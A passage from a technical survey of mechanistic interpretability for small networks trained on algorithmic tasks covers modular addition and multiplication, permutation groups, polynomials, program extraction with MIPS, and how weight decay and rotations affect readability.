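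This makes the shapes much less mysterious, but it doesn't fully explain the low percentages, because the test scores each component separately and two pure waves at different frequencies would pass. The percentages are the share of networks that meet one strict standard of tidiness, and a network that fails it could still be readable.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues also make the larger claim that Clock, Pizza and the other reported solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one can identify a number from its remainders if the divisors have no common factor. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. To add modulo 15, one could add modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, then find the number that fits both results.

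Waves can do something similar. With modulus 66, a wave at frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds the same way to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Mathematicians call such a set a coset. A prime modulus like 59 doesn't divide up this way, but a wave at frequency 17 still nearly repeats every 7 numbers, because 17 × 7 is 119, one more than twice 59. If the wave peaks at 0, its value is at least 0.97 at 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

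Each frequency favours a different approximate coset containing the answer, and adding the logits picks out the number these cosets share. He et al. similarly describe their own two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for modulus n. McCracken and colleagues estimate that the right answer's lead over every wrong one will be more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, if

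m > (2·ln(n) − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ at about 0.156 and ρ at 0.5, this simplifies to m > ln(n). For modulus 113, ln(n) is 4.7, so five frequencies should be enough, and the original transformer used five. The match is partly luck, since other choices of δ and ρ give other numbers and the derivation relies on approximations. Better evidence comes from networks trained on moduli from single digits to several thousand, in which the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

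The experiments also help with a question left open by Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem and networks both involved every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks use every frequency when they receive each number as a separate input with no embedding. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, though McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

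### What the abstract description leaves out

Describing all these networks as one algorithm is useful because someone who has studied one network knows what to look for in the next, even if it has a different depth or type of attention. McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, over a grid of learning rates and strengths of weight decay that differed by up to a factor of 100,000. In much of the grid, accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced neurons with fitted waves. The later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula, with waves in the sum a + b as well as in a and b separately.

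But that test supports the claim that neurons follow waves more than the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem. The paper acknowledges that any neuron following a wave satisfies its theorem about approximate cosets, because the definition is so broad. Once we know a neuron's wave, we therefore learn very little more from the fact that it responds to an approximate coset. For example, a wave at frequency 17 that peaks at 0 is positive on 29 of the 59 numbers, and all 29 count as one approximate coset.

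The abstract description also omits details that might matter to a user of the network. A Pizza network has a smaller margin when its inputs are nearly opposite on its circles, while an ideal Clock network has the same margin for every pair. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to programs that implement the same search method with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but anyone who wants to predict a network's errors or edit its weights still has to know which kind it is.

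Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same in detail too. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the totals entering the neurons at one frequency. In both networks the totals formed a filled disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A Clock network should already have combined the angles by this stage, which would place the totals on a circle.

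They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With both constant and full attention, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, as the Pizza algorithm implies. They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures over all combinations of a, b and c, and found that neither measure always separated the two designs.

This is good evidence that the label "Clock" oversimplified the full-attention networks, and it fits their gradient symmetricity of 33%. It is weaker evidence that the two designs use an identical algorithm, because the paper's statistics still show a large difference in gradient symmetricity between them. In the full-attention networks, some neurons also received a wave in a + b, so attention was doing a little multiplication.

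The paper also has a theorem implying that the Clock pattern cannot occur at this stage. However, the theorem assumes that each neuron's total is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already rules out multiplying the waves earlier. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in two attention heads of the modulo 113 network, and experiments on modulus 59 cannot refute that measurement.

### Using an explanation to prove something

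Part of this dispute is about when two explanations count as the same, which is hard to settle by looking at plots. With compact proofs, we can judge an explanation more objectively, by how much testing it makes unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the explanation can come from any method.

In the approach of Gross and colleagues, a proof combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the network's true accuracy is at least that number. A wrong explanation of how the network works can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy low, but the guarantee still holds.

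In their networks for finding the largest of four numbers, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and the influences of different numbers add up in a simple way. This explanation lets one proof check only lists built from at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. That leaves roughly 64³, or 262,000, combinations instead of 16.8 million.

The accuracy that a proof guarantees can depend heavily on how carefully it bounds the parts that the explanation leaves out. The proof that guaranteed 70.2% accuracy would have guaranteed only 34.9% with a cruder bound on those parts, and it would have taken about as much computation.

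Those networks had attention but no layer of neurons. Modular addition is a harder test because most of the unexplained computation happens in the neurons. Earlier studies had confirmed what the hidden layer does to the waves only by running the network on every input, which explains nothing about the layer by the standard of compact proofs.

### The hidden layer as an approximate integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* tries to explain it. The researchers trained constant-attention networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 59, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01. They studied one network in detail and found three regularities in its weights.

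Nearly every neuron has one main frequency, which is the same in its input and output weights. The phase of its output wave (how far the wave is shifted) is almost exactly twice the phase of its input wave. The phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports a more general version of the phase rule, in which the output phase is the sum of separate phases for a and b. The input weights in that study were closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to smooth sines.

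These regularities mean that the neurons at one frequency together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Write s for half the summed angle, w(a+b)/2, and leave aside the Pizza factor, which is the same for every neuron. A neuron with phase φ then receives a total proportional to cos(s+φ). It sets the total to zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by cos(wc+2φ) to get its contribution to the logit for c. With infinitely many evenly spaced phases, the sum over neurons would become

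∫ ReLU(cos(s+φ)) · cos(wc+2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs for its logits.

A network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the area with rectangles, one per neuron. The size of a neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width, and the value of the curve at the neuron's phase is its height. For the correct answer, the exact integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons of equal weight would give between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a + b, and sixteen would give between 0.65 and 0.69. In the main network, the phases at frequency 12 were about 0.054 radians apart on average, equivalent to about 116 neurons evenly spaced around the circle.

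This description explains why no single neuron in the layer has to multiply or double anything, and what the doubled phases are for.

### An error bound without testing every input

The integral description also leads to a bound on the error. The curve is never steeper than 2, so a narrow rectangle cannot differ much from the area it replaces. Adding up the largest possible error of each rectangle, plus an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c. Calculating it takes one pass over the relevant weights, without running the network on any pair of numbers.

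The table compares this bound with the actual error, which the researchers measured on every input. Both are given as fractions of the average size of the integral. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 1, so a bound below 1 is informative.

| Frequency | Actual error | Bound from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

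The bounds are informative but loose, at roughly 10 to 16 times the actual error. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, but the researchers did not know how to account for this efficiently.

The bounds also don't apply to the whole network's accuracy. The positive part of a number x equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the bounds cover only the |x|/2 term. They leave out the x/2 term, along with smaller contributions from information that bypasses the neurons and from other terms. The result is a partial compact proof that covers the part of the network that had been hardest to explain. The researchers list a bound that neglects nothing as future work.

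The omitted half affected which formula fit best. For the main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula 86%, even though constant attention should have led to Pizza. When the researchers kept only the absolute-value half, Pizza explained 99% and Clock 85%. The network was using the Pizza algorithm and then correcting for the algorithm's weak pairs.

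The correction comes from a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are nearly opposite, the first factor is close to +1, so the correction supports the right answer just where the main term fails. If it were a quarter as strong as the main term, the combined factor would range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues give the same formula for their extra circles. Those circles had little effect in their finished network, which was trained with 200 times as much weight decay. That fits their conjecture about pruning, though neither paper compares the two settings.

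### The check on 150 more networks

The researchers trained another 150 networks with different random starting weights and different training pairs. Of the 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron that wasn't mostly constant. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed to match. The remaining 24 departed further from the pattern.

The other regularities were less consistent, even among the 100 best-matching networks. Phase doubling held closely at every key frequency in 78 of them, and the phases were roughly evenly spaced in 54.

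The researchers calculated error bounds only for those 100 networks, which had 358 pairs of network and key frequency. In 295 pairs (82%), the actual errors were small enough to support the integral description. For these pairs, the median bound was 47% of the error from predicting zero, and 99% of the bounds were below that error.

The integral account therefore describes most of these networks, but a sizeable minority fit it poorly or were left out of the final check. All the networks had the same design and task, and the researchers chose training settings to produce perfect accuracy on every pair. Weight decay was weak compared with the runs by Nanda and by Zhong and their colleagues, yet most neurons still had one dominant frequency, so this much structure did not require strong pressure toward small weights. The researchers say their method is highly labour-intensive and would need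 automated tools to be practical on other networks.

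## Surveys of other algorithmic tasks

Networks trained on modular addition may be unusually easy to read, because the task's symmetry gives a natural description in sines and cosines. Researchers have also studied small networks that combine permutations, multiply, evaluate polynomials or process lists. They could read many of these too, but often only after their first explanation proved incomplete or they had searched for the right basis.

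### Combining shuffles

One of the original grokking tasks was to combine two shuffles of five objects. A shuffle specifies where the object in each position goes, and five objects have 120 possible shuffles. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as some single shuffle, which the network has to identify. The order matters, unlike in addition. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

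The 120 shuffles form a mathematical group, which means that combining any two gives another of the 120 and that every shuffle can be undone. The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used this shared structure in *A Toy Model of Universality* to extend the Clock algorithm to any finite group.

Their method relies on matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Every finite group has representations, which assign each member a square matrix so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 and rotate points around a circle. Their entries are the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found. For shuffles of five cards, the obvious matrices are 5 × 5, with a 1 in each column to show where a card goes. Removing a part that is the same for every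 shuffle leaves 4 × 4 matrices, known as the standard representation. An even simpler representation, the sign, is 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Look up the matrices for the two shuffles.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

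In the standard representation, the sum in step 3 is the number of cards back in their original positions, minus one. The right answer puts all five cards back and scores 4, while a candidate that is wrong by a single swap puts three back and scores 2.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the sign and standard scores accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only these two scores as the logits cut the test loss by 70%. Deleting the combined shuffle's standard matrix from the neurons' output raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 from guessing. The researchers found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups, both with and without attention.

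They did not fully explain how the neurons multiply matrices, though. In the neurons that used the standard representation, the matrix product accounted for only 11% of the variation. The two input matrices accounted for most of the rest, and 12% remained unexplained.

### Sorting shuffles into piles

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network but concluded instead that each neuron checks a simple fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5.

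The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second fills position 5 with the card from some position. The card ends up in position 5 only if these two positions are the same. To compare them, a neuron can give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtract one shuffle's value from the other's. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second fills position 5 from position 2, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0, so the card ends up in position 5. If the second fills position 5 from position 4 instead, the difference is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the card ends up elsewhere.

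This neuron responds the same way to all shuffles that move the card in position 1 to the same place, so it sorts the 120 shuffles of five cards into five sets of 24, called cosets. Other neurons use sets that are harder to describe in terms of cards, such as six sets of 20. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final positions is enough to identify the shuffle.

A neuron that turns negative totals into zero can't distinguish a match from a total of −4. Stander and colleagues say that other neurons, with the signs reversed, compensate for this.

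They tested the account on 128 networks trained on shuffles of five objects and 100 trained on shuffles of six. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, sorting the shuffles into suitable piles reduced the variation in the neuron's input, and in most cases almost none remained within a pile. Removing the neurons that did not fit the account left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, and the other two still got 98% and 99% right. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, so that matching values no longer cancelled, but not when they reversed both signs.

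Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own account just as well. The number of cards that a candidate sends to the same place as the right answer is its standard score plus one. A network that counts these agreements would therefore rank the candidates in the same order as one that multiplies matrices, so the logits can't show which method a network uses.

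### What both explanations left out

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts describe real properties of the neurons but leave out how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how the network does the multiplication. The coset account does not specify which values a neuron should assign to its cosets, and it only loosely constrains the output weights.

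They also repeated the coset paper's interventions on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't use exact cosets, because a group with a prime number of members can't be split into smaller equal sets with more than one member each. Yet each intervention changed performance in the same direction as before. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

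The missing structure is easiest to see in the standard representation. Wu and colleagues found that all the neurons for this representation use the same list of position values. Each of the 25 combinations of starting and final positions has at least one neuron. An active neuron lowers the logit of every candidate that makes the move that neuron checks, relative to the other candidates.

The right answer makes five moves, one for each card, and the total for each move is zero, so no active neuron lowers its logit in this way. A wrong answer's five totals also add up to zero, because the same five values are added and subtracted. But they aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers that answer's logit. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and output weights of standard size, the closest wrong answers have logits 2 below the right answer's. This gap is the same for every pair of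 input shuffles.

### How much the explanation could prove

The constant gap also makes a compact proof possible. A program builds an idealised network with exactly shared values and measures its gap using a single pair of shuffles. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones on each pair. If that distance is smaller than the gap, the real network must be right on that pair.

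Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two shuffles of five objects. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. Checking a network with the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The coset explanation guaranteed only 0% for every network, even when the researchers trained networks without an output term that this explanation ignores.

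Most guarantees from the new explanation were close to 100% or 0%, and they averaged 50.4%. On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fitted the explanation, and their guarantees averaged 91.7%. All 100 had the properties noticed in the two earlier papers, so a reader relying on those properties would have thought every network was understood.

The comparison has limits. The 0.75 seconds does not include the time spent finding the position values. The step that finds them was also fragile, so the researchers ran it several times on each network and kept the result with the best guarantee. A guarantee of 0% also doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the coset account may have allowed for larger errors than necessary.

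The explanation fit fewer networks for some other groups. It failed for 48% of networks trained on shuffles of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even shuffles of five. So readability varied a lot between groups, even among small networks that learn exact tasks.

### Larger norms and poorer fits

In the networks that did not fit, either the position values differed from neuron to neuron or neurons were missing for some combinations of positions.

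The networks with inconsistent position values tended to have a larger weight norm and a higher loss. This is direct evidence of a link between norm and readability within one task. All 100 networks had the same design, training pairs and weight decay, so neither the task nor the weight decay can explain the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent networks got stuck in a poor solution by chance. They also point out that shared position values give every input the same margin, as the margin theory of Morwani and colleagues predicts for the best solution at a given norm.

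Still, this is a correlation, and readability here means fitting one particular explanation. The inconsistent values varied along only two directions, so a better explanation might cover them. The researchers report no similar link with norm for the networks with missing combinations. When they trained on the even shuffles, they tried to reduce this second fault by doubling the number of neurons and making weight decay 200 times weaker, but this had no significant effect. Because they changed both settings at once, the result is weak evidence about weight decay alone, but it gives no reason to think a stronger penalty would have fixed the problem.

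Weight norm also does not easily explain which representations a network learns. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on shuffles of five objects, changing only the random start. The networks usually learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others or used more than two. They learned the standard representation more often than a variant that multiplies it by the sign, although the variant performs better at the same weight norm.

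Wu and colleagues suggest that circuit size explains this preference instead. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one for the variant needs 100. They also found that networks learned representations with smaller circuits more often. Chughtai and colleagues describe three of the less common representations as about equally frequent, so the ranking among those is uncertain. But for the standard representation and its variant, circuit size predicts the networks' preference better than weight norm does.

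### Multiplication in the wrong order

Randomly relabeling the numbers would hide the waves in a modular addition network. In a multiplication network, the waves are hidden even when the numbers keep their usual labels.

Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 3² is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. The table gives the exponent for each number.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
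| **Exponent of 3** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply two nonzero numbers modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3 and add the exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Since 3⁶ is 1, we add the exponents modulo 6. Similarly, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, and their exponents add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so 4 × 5 is 3³, which is 6.

Every prime modulus has a number whose powers give all the nonzero remainders. Replacing each nonzero remainder with its exponent therefore turns the multiplication table modulo 113, without its zeros, into the addition table modulo 112. A network could use the Clock algorithm for both tasks, but for multiplication its waves would be functions of the exponents instead of the numbers.

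Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). They applied a Fourier transform with the numbers in their usual order and concluded that multiplication uses all the frequencies, while addition uses only a few. They did not attempt a full account of the algorithm.

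One of their experiments suggested that the two tasks were more alike. They took a transformer that had learned addition, froze its middle layers, and trained only new input and output weights for multiplication. When training data was scarce, it learned multiplication faster than a new network. Transfer from multiplication to addition also helped. But reusing the input weights from addition made multiplication harder to learn. We would expect this if the two networks combine waves in the same way but assign them to the numbers in a different order.

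Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, looked at the weights in both orders. The network had the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues' modulo 113 addition network, but learned to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112. It memorised its examples by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

| Measure | Ordinary order | Exponent order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding on a few frequencies (Gini) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
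| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with one dominant frequency, out of 512 | 0 | 496 |

Both columns describe the same trained network and differ only in the order of the numbers. One of the four key frequencies, 56, alternates between two values as the exponent increases. It separates the numbers that are squares modulo 113 from those that aren't, much as the sign separates even shuffles from odd ones.

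Nguyen reports sparse frequencies for ten primes between 59 and 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of runs at modulus 113. The evidence is less complete than for addition, because Nguyen reports no tests that delete the key frequencies or that delete everything except them. Nguyen also trained a two-layer transformer that computes aᵇ modulo 41 with perfect accuracy, but has not yet worked out its mechanism.

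Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) had already used the exponent order in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, where they wrote down weights for multiplication as cosines of the exponents. They then trained a network without attention to multiply modulo 97 and reordered its weights by exponent. The weights became more like single waves as training continued, and the network grokked. They applied the Fourier transform after reordering, although Nguyen says they used the ordinary transform. Two groups published very different pictures of multiplication in the same year because only one had used the right basis.

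### Polynomials that networks learn and miss

Polynomials combine addition and multiplication, and some are much harder for networks to learn than others. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on polynomials modulo 97. For some of these polynomials, the table gives the smallest share of input pairs that was enough training data for a transformer to generalise.

| Formula | Training share needed |
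|---|---|
| (a + b)² | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% |
| 2a + b | 50% |
| ab + b | 50% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% |
| a³ + ab | 90% |

The networks that learned (a + b)² and (a + b)³ had embeddings with a few strong frequencies. The network trained on a² + ab + b² with 30% of the pairs did not generalise, and its embedding had no such pattern. In this survey, clear Fourier patterns and generalisation usually appeared together. But the researchers say they could derive exact algorithms in only a few cases, so most of these networks cannot be read as tested algorithms.

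Furuta and colleagues explain the difference by whether a polynomial can be built from factors such as a + b. That can't be the whole explanation, because a² + ab + b² also has factors modulo 97: it equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b). Doshi and colleagues propose a more general condition. They hypothesise that networks can learn any formula of the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b))

where g₁, g₂ and h can be any functions on the numbers modulo p. The network would convert each input separately, add the results, and convert the sum into the answer. For (a + b)², g₁ and g₂ leave the numbers unchanged and h squares the sum. For multiplication, g₁ and g₂ look up the exponents and h converts their sum back into a number, with zero as a special case. Their experiments showed a clear difference in test accuracy between formulas that have this form and formulas that don't, but they have no proof.

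Furuta and colleagues found that their networks for ab + a + b and for multiplication both used all the frequencies. The formula ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication with the inputs and the answer shifted by one. If the network uses the multiplication algorithm, reordering the embedding by the exponent of a + 1 should reveal a few key frequencies, but Furuta and colleagues did not try this.

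Doshi and colleagues also built networks by hand for arbitrary polynomials, using one part to compute each product and another to add the results. With enough neurons, these networks can compute polynomials that standard networks fail to learn from examples. An understandable set of weights therefore exists for these tasks, but ordinary training does not find it, with or without weight decay.

Furuta and colleagues found that a network learned a² + ab + b² more easily when they also trained it on the related formulas a² + b² and (a + b)². This makes sense because a² + ab + b² is half the sum of the other two.

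### Sparse circuits for parity

In sparse parity, only a few digits in a string affect the answer. Pearce and colleagues could see the solution in a chart of the weights. Merrill and colleagues (2023) proposed a related account, in which grokking is a competition between sparse and dense subnetworks. Furuta and colleagues cite this paper among work that attributes late generalisation to a network becoming sparser as one subnetwork comes to dominate.

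Such a change would leave fewer neurons to study, but they could still be hard to understand. In the shuffling networks, researchers could identify the important neurons well before they could explain how those neurons worked together.

### Turning networks into Python

All of these explanations required people to recognise some mathematical structure. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the process. Their method, MIPS, trains a network on examples of a task and tries to convert what the network learned into a short Python program.

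They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry information forward in a set of numbers called the hidden state. The method has four steps.

1. Train networks of different sizes, and look for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite the hidden state in a simpler basis, and round weights that are very close to whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network's behaviour then becomes a set of lookup tables.
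4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and insert them into a Python loop.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which the method labelled with two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. At each step, the resulting program takes the two input digits and the previous carry. It sets the answer digit to 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two are. This is how people add on paper. The researchers also proved, partly by hand, that the program works for binary numbers of any length.

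The second step can determine whether the program is readable. When the task was to add the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step had five variables that started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. It updated them with complicated sums and output 483 minus one of the variables. With the second step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Converting a network into code therefore doesn't guarantee that people can follow the result.

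Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest working networks, which is a form of simplicity pressure, but the resulting weights usually looked random. A recurrent network can mix the numbers in its hidden state in countless ways and reverse the mixing later without changing its answers. The researchers suggest that networks tend to store whole numbers messily because there are many more messy ways to do so than tidy ones. A small penalty on the weights' absolute values sometimes helped by aligning the stored numbers with individual parts of the hidden state.

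### What the automatic method could not extract

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers chose these tasks by hand, favouring ones they expected their type of network to learn, and discarded any on which they couldn't train a network to 100% accuracy. The success rate of about half therefore applies only to selected tasks that a small network had already mastered. Many of the successes were also very simple. In 13 of the 32, the program only had to repeat a recent item or add up the last few.

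Small changes to a task could make the method fail. It worked for the parity of the last two bits, the last three bits and all the bits so far, but not the last four bits. It extracted a program for running totals modulo 3, but not modulo 4 through 8.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes, as when the task was to subtract the absolute value of one number from that of another, the hidden states almost formed separate clusters. But noise or curvature put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly. They note that a person could still recognise the formula from such a table. In other tasks, such as finding the most common number so far in a list, the network stored information as a continuous quantity. The method assumes a limited set of separate states, so it could not describe this solution even though the network was perfectly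 accurate.

The paper doesn't give a specific reason for each failure on running totals. The networks may have arranged the remainders in a circle, as modular addition networks do, while MIPS looks for bits and regular grids. But that would not easily explain the failure modulo 4, since four evenly spaced points on a circle form a square, which MIPS should be able to label with two bits.

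## Theory: why a simple function can have weights that are hard to read

Keeping a running total modulo 4 takes one line to describe, but MIPS could not convert a network that did it perfectly into a program. A function is the full table of inputs and answers, and many different sets of weights can compute the same table, some much easier to read than others. Addition modulo 113 is the same simple function whether a network computes it with five waves or with the lookup table that Morwani and colleagues constructed.

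Weight decay affects the function only through the weights, so whether it makes networks more readable depends on which of these sets of weights it favours.

### Why simplicity pressure could help

Needless complications usually increase the weight norm. Suppose two neurons receive the same input through a weight of 1 and pass on their results through weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, so the pair makes the network harder to read and adds 4 to the sum of the squared weights without affecting the output. Shrinking both neurons equally also leaves the output unchanged, so weight decay can shrink the pair toward zero without raising the training loss.

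Needless mixing often increases the sum of squared weights too. Suppose two linear layers, which only compute weighted sums, have to pass on two numbers x and y unchanged. If each layer simply copies both numbers, the squared weights add up to 4. If the first layer instead passes on x + y and y, and the second recovers x by subtraction, they add up to 6. More generally, if the first layer stretches some direction by a factor s, the second has to shrink it by the same factor. This contributes s² + 1/s² to the total, which is 2 when s is 1 and 4.25 when s is 2. Weight decay therefore favours layers that don't stretch anything.

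Trained networks provide some evidence of this. In the shuffling networks that Wu and colleagues studied, inconsistent position values were associated with a larger weight norm.

According to an early hypothesis about grokking, gradient descent favours general circuits even without weight decay. Each training example strengthens the parts of the network that help to answer it, so a circuit that answers hundreds of examples is strengthened much more often than one that answers a single example. Updates for other examples can also damage the narrow circuit before its own example comes up again. On this view, narrow circuits gradually merge into broader ones, until the network can cover more examples only by computing the actual rule. Weight decay and randomness in training speed this up by weakening the narrow circuits.

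Critics argued that gradual merging should happen in most networks and produce smooth learning curves, so it does not explain why grokking is unusual. Arithmetic may have only two good solutions, memorising and the true rule, with no useful stages in between. Critics also questioned whether training could remove a narrow circuit that still helped with some examples. Supporters answered that a large network can usually weaken one circuit while strengthening another, without raising the loss. Informal tests did not settle the dispute, as raising the learning rate after memorisation sped up generalisation on one arithmetic task but disrupted training on others.

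Later evidence is mixed. The modulo 23 network of He and colleagues learned that a + b equals b + a before it learned the full rule, so there can be an intermediate stage. But the modulo 113 network was trained on all the training examples at every step, so the examples that train a narrow circuit were always present. A general circuit could still have had an advantage, because more examples strengthened it at each step.

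Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not guarantee readable networks. "General" here means that a circuit helps to answer many training examples, and such a circuit could still spread its computation over hundreds of neurons in a confusing way.

### Rotating two layers against each other

Some kinds of mixing don't increase the weight decay penalty. In the example with two linear layers, the first layer could rotate x and y by 45 degrees, passing on 0.71(x − y) and 0.71(x + y), and the second layer would then rotate them back. The table compares this with the two earlier versions.

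| | Copy | Add, then subtract | Rotate by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers between the layers, for inputs 3 and 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 1.41, 2.83 |
| Final outputs | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 6 | 5.66 |

Each copying layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0, so both the squares and the absolute values add up to 2. Each rotating layer has four weights of size 0.71. Their squares also add up to 2, but their absolute values add up to 2.83. Weight decay therefore penalises copying and rotating equally, while a penalty on absolute values is smaller for copying. The difference grows with the size of the layer. For 64 numbers, a rotation that mixes all of them equally has 8 times the sum of absolute values of a copying layer, but the same sum of squares.

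The same is true of any two linear layers. If A is the first layer's block of weights, B is the second's, and R is a rotation with reverse Rᵀ, then

(B·Rᵀ)·(R·A) = B·A

The function stays the same. The norm does too, because a rotation does not change the sum of the squared weights. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses both facts to compress language models by looking for rotated versions of a model's weights that are easier to store compactly.

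A ReLU between the layers removes this freedom. With inputs 1 and 3, the rotated layer produces −1.41 and 2.83. The ReLU changes the negative number to 0, and the second layer then outputs 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. Only two kinds of change to ReLU neurons always preserve the output: reordering the neurons, and scaling up a neuron's input weights while scaling down its output weights to match. Individual ReLU neurons are therefore a more natural place to look for meaning than the numbers between two linear layers.

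Transformers contain both kinds of place. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Every layer reads and writes through linear weights, so someone can rotate the whole stream and adjust those weights to compensate. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the adjusted weights undo the rotation before a layer's neurons apply their nonlinearity and restore it afterwards, so the neurons receive the same inputs as before. LayerNorm, a common component, prevents arbitrary rotations because it subtracts the average of the numbers, which treats one direction differently from the rest. But *SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to convert a network with LayerNorm into an equivalent one that allows any rotation.

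Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with 200 million weights and a version of LayerNorm that treats all directions alike. Randomly rotating the model's weights barely changed its loss.

Separately trained networks may differ by such a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of a 70-million-parameter language model, each trained from different random weights. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes a network's internal numbers as combinations of a few of them. One copy's dictionary reconstructed another copy's internal numbers worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, the dictionary worked nearly as well as it did on the original copy. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.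 This is only one study of small models, but it suggests that someone who has learned to read one network may need to find a new basis to read another.

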